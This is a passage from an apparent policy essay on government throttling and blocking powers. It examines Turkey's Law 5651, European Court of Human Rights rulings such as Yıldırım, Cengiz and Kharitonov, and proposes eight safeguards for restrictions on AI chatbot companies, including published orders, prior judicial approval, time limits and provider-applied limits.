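The history of Law 5651 is good evidence for the third premise. Throttling was at first a sanction for failing to provide a contact address. Many companies that appointed representatives promised to keep resisting improper requests, since the penalties for refusing to remove content were still fairly mild. As the free expression group ARTICLE 19 (2022) explained, the 2022 amendments then extended the threat of throttling to companies that refused, so a company could now be throttled for protecting its users. ARTICLE 19, Human Rights Watch and İFÖD had warned the companies in 2020 not to open offices in Turkey for this reason.

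A defender of throttling powers can reply that the nine early slowdowns needed no statute, so refusing to pass a safety law won't protect anyone from a government willing to throttle without legal authority. This answers the premise about powers but not the one about equipment. No government can slow one service without devices that recognise its traffic, and once a country has installed them for safety, a later government can use them to slow a newspaper's website.

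The conclusion that a safety power "will" be used against speech is stronger than the premises support. The Turkish authorities have never used the slow procedure in Law 5651, but they have used the emergency power at least five times since 2022. This evidence comes from only one country, but it suggests that a government intent on silencing people uses the quickest power it has. A slow safety power with strong safeguards would add little danger in a country that already has a fast power. Creating both the power and the equipment to discipline a chatbot company would be much riskier in a country that has neither.

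### The human rights test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to express and receive information. A restriction on this freedom must have a basis in law that is precise enough for people to foresee its effects. It must also pursue one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as public safety, preventing crime or protecting health, and be necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim.

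In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights applied these tests to a block on Google Sites. A Turkish court had blocked the whole service to stop access to one site hosted there, which insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The block also cut off the page where Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work. The European court found a violation because Turkish law did not authorise so wide a block and the Turkish judges had not considered whether a narrower one would be enough.

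*Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015) concerned a block on all of YouTube over ten videos. The Turkish government argued that the three law lecturers who complained were not victims, since the order wasn't aimed at them. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed because they used YouTube for their work, uploading as well as watching, and had no equivalent to it. It also found that no Turkish statute allowed a court to block the whole site. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Turkey changed the law before the judgment to permit such blocks under certain conditions. The court did not rule on the new version.

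The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) gives the most detailed account of missing safeguards. Kharitonov ran a news site about electronic publishing. His site shared an IP address with a collection of folk stories about cannabis, and when Russia blocked the address, it blocked both. Nobody had warned him, no court had approved the block, and no official had to check what else used the address. He never saw the decision, even after he sued. The court found that Russian law gave him no adequate protection against abuse and no effective remedy.

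The reasoning in these three cases very probably covers a service that a government deliberately slows, although none of them involved one. The Turkish measure in *Yıldırım* was not a complete ban on internet access, but the court held that its limited effects did not make it less significant. The *Kharitonov* judgment also quotes a Council of Europe recommendation that internet providers' management of traffic should be transparent, necessary and proportionate. The recommendation isn't binding, but it shows that European governments had considered slowed traffic as well as blocked websites.

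The duty to consider narrower measures supports some partial restrictions. A regulator can more easily justify switching off the feature that makes fake nude pictures than blocking the whole chatbot. Throttling is harder to justify than disabling a feature, because it slows lawful answers along with dangerous ones. It can also affect unrelated services, as it did when Russia slowed Reddit and Microsoft while targeting Twitter. Under *Kharitonov*, an authority must prevent such effects.

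As under the EU's AI Act, coercive restrictions would be the hardest to defend because the regulator could fine the company instead. These judgments don't settle whether a court would accept one. All three governments' measures failed the first test, legality, so the judges never had to decide whether a precise and properly supervised restriction would be proportionate.

Under *Cengiz*, some users also lack standing to challenge a restriction. The court contrasted the lecturers with a man who had only listened to music on two blocked streaming sites and could find the same music elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has built her work around one model might count as a victim of a restriction on it, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and could use another probably wouldn't.

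### Eight safeguards

Turkish law already contains versions of three common safeguards: approval by a judge, a right to see official documents, and appeal. Each has failed at least once, so it matters how a safeguard works when the authorities don't cooperate.

A law on AI should specify the duty whose breach allows a restriction, the measures available and the official who can order them. Article 60(10) of Turkey's Law 5809 doesn't define a "measure", set a maximum slowdown or specify which services it covers. Precise wording makes violations easier to prove but can't prevent them. In *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2020), the authorities had blocked entire opposition news sites, in breach of a requirement to specify the offending content. A parliament can also rewrite a precise law, as Turkey's did in 2022.

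**Prior court approval.** Turkish emergency orders take effect before a judge reviews them. Human Rights Watch calculates that the government can restrict communication for up to 72 hours this way, longer than any slowdown in the table. The eight-hour slowdown of November 2022 ended before the deadline for sending the order to a judge. In the three cases where the approval date is known, a judge approved the order within a day, which may mean that the grounds were strong or that nobody examined them. The UN human rights office recommends requiring approval beforehand. A regulator facing a cyberattack in progress may need an exception of a few hours, but a dispute over missing documents is not urgent enough to justify one.

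The clearest failure in the Turkish record is the lack of a published order. The courts told BTK that it couldn't call documents confidential without saying why. When campaigners asked about the September 2025 slowdown, BTK cited and accepted those judgments but refused again, on the ground that the president's office was responsible for the classification. The Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Press Release concerning the Judgment Finding a Violation* (2023) describes an earlier case in which BTK had wrongly refused to release statistics on blocked websites. The court's *Yaman Akdeniz Application (3)* (2025) concerns an applicant who was again refused information, in this case about crime statistics, despite a final judgment.

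A right to request a copy of an order after the event is therefore too weak. The law could instead make orders valid only once they are on a public register, so that no internet provider or AI company has to obey an unpublished one. Companies that fear the government might obey anyway, but the government would have to act to keep the restriction in place, whereas now it only has to ignore requests for the order. If publishing the full reasons would help attackers misuse a model, the regulator could withhold the technical details and publish the rest.

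Internet providers can't easily put a message inside an encrypted connection, so a throttled user sees only a slow page. Providers could text their customers instead, but an AI company can do better by showing a notice in the chatbot itself that gives the legal basis and explains how to appeal. Interveners in *Kharitonov* told the court that users of blocked sites in France and the United Kingdom should see a page explaining their right to challenge the order.

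A time limit prevents a restriction from continuing because officials forget about it or extend it out of habit, but it does little against a restriction timed for a protest. The European court has called news a "perishable commodity" that can lose its value within a short delay, and 21 hours were enough to cover the night when the opposition was trying to gather its supporters. OONI suspects that short restrictions suit governments, since they avoid most of the cost of a long one. Time limits are more useful against restrictions meant to coerce AI companies, because those restrictions need weeks to work. The law should also forbid renewal on the same facts, or officials could keep renewing a 30-day restriction.

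Independent measurement by OONI, which needed no permission from BTK, worked as a safeguard in 2025 when the official safeguards did not. However, the evidence it produced did not by itself restore anyone's connection. AI companies could add to this evidence by publishing their connection speeds by country and network, which would reveal the milder slowdowns that handshake tests miss.

**Appeal.** Turkish courts have often ruled against the authorities, with little effect. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court found that Article 9 of Law 5651, another blocking provision, was a structural problem and gave parliament a year to fix it, but parliament did nothing. VOA reported that the court annulled the article in January 2024, effective only from that October. Lower courts have also ignored the Constitutional Court. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocked 232,000 websites in 2025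 as digital censorship expanded* cites a finding that courts in one Istanbul district failed to comply with its rulings 99% of the time.

An appeal is more useful if the restriction ends automatically when the authority misses a deadline or disobeys the judge. Users as well as companies need the right to appeal, because a company that wants good relations with the government may decide not to.

A regulator should have to test rival models in the same way and restrict any that fail by the same margin. This would make it harder to slow foreign apps while promoting a state-backed one, as Russia did with MAX, and would have helped to answer the suspicion that Washington was retaliating against Anthropic. Equal treatment would not have protected Turks in 2025, when the authorities slowed eight or nine platforms at once, because a government that wants to suppress communication can restrict every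 company equally.

### Limits applied by the provider

A limit that the AI company applies itself avoids some of these problems and can be more precise. It needs no new equipment in the network, so it leaves none behind for a later government to use. The company also knows about the order, can tell its users and can take the government to court.

Turkey's treatment of X shows the limits of this argument. In the autumn of 2026 the authorities ordered platforms to withhold hundreds of accounts, citing public safety. The Associated Press's *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reports that 21 organisations asked the companies to refuse. The orders continued, and İFÖD's *Üç Ayda On Yılın Toplamı Aşıldı* (2026) counts at least 4,947 X accounts blocked from September to November, 2,810 of them in November alone. The three-month total exceeds the number blocked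 in 2015–2025 under Article 8/A of Law 5651, although it also includes orders under Article 8. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reports that the targets included journalists, LGBTI+ groups, and people posting about a climate summit and a financial scandal.

İFÖD could count these restrictions, which no one can do with slowdowns, but their visibility didn't stop them. Their precision may even have made them easier to impose, because withholding 5,000 accounts leaves most users undisturbed, unlike slowing X for a whole city, which annoys millions of people. Similarly, a government that would hesitate to block a chatbot for everyone might quietly have it closed to a few hundred activists.

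Provider-applied limits are still less open to abuse than network throttling, but only if the company is free to refuse and go to court, and discloses who asked for the limit. That freedom is doubtful where police can arrest the company's local staff. An informal request, like the White House's to OpenAI, can leave users with as little to challenge as a slow connection does.

The risk of abuse also depends on whether a limit applies to a feature or to certain users. Switching off a feature for everyone is hard to aim at critics, but an order to serve only verified users is much easier to misuse because it links users' names to records of what they asked. Turkish prosecutors can already demand users' identities from social networks, and many people tell a chatbot things they would never post. A regulator that needs identity checks to stop cyberattacks should require them only for the dangerous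 feature, leave the records with the company, and let the police see those records only with a judge's order in an individual case.
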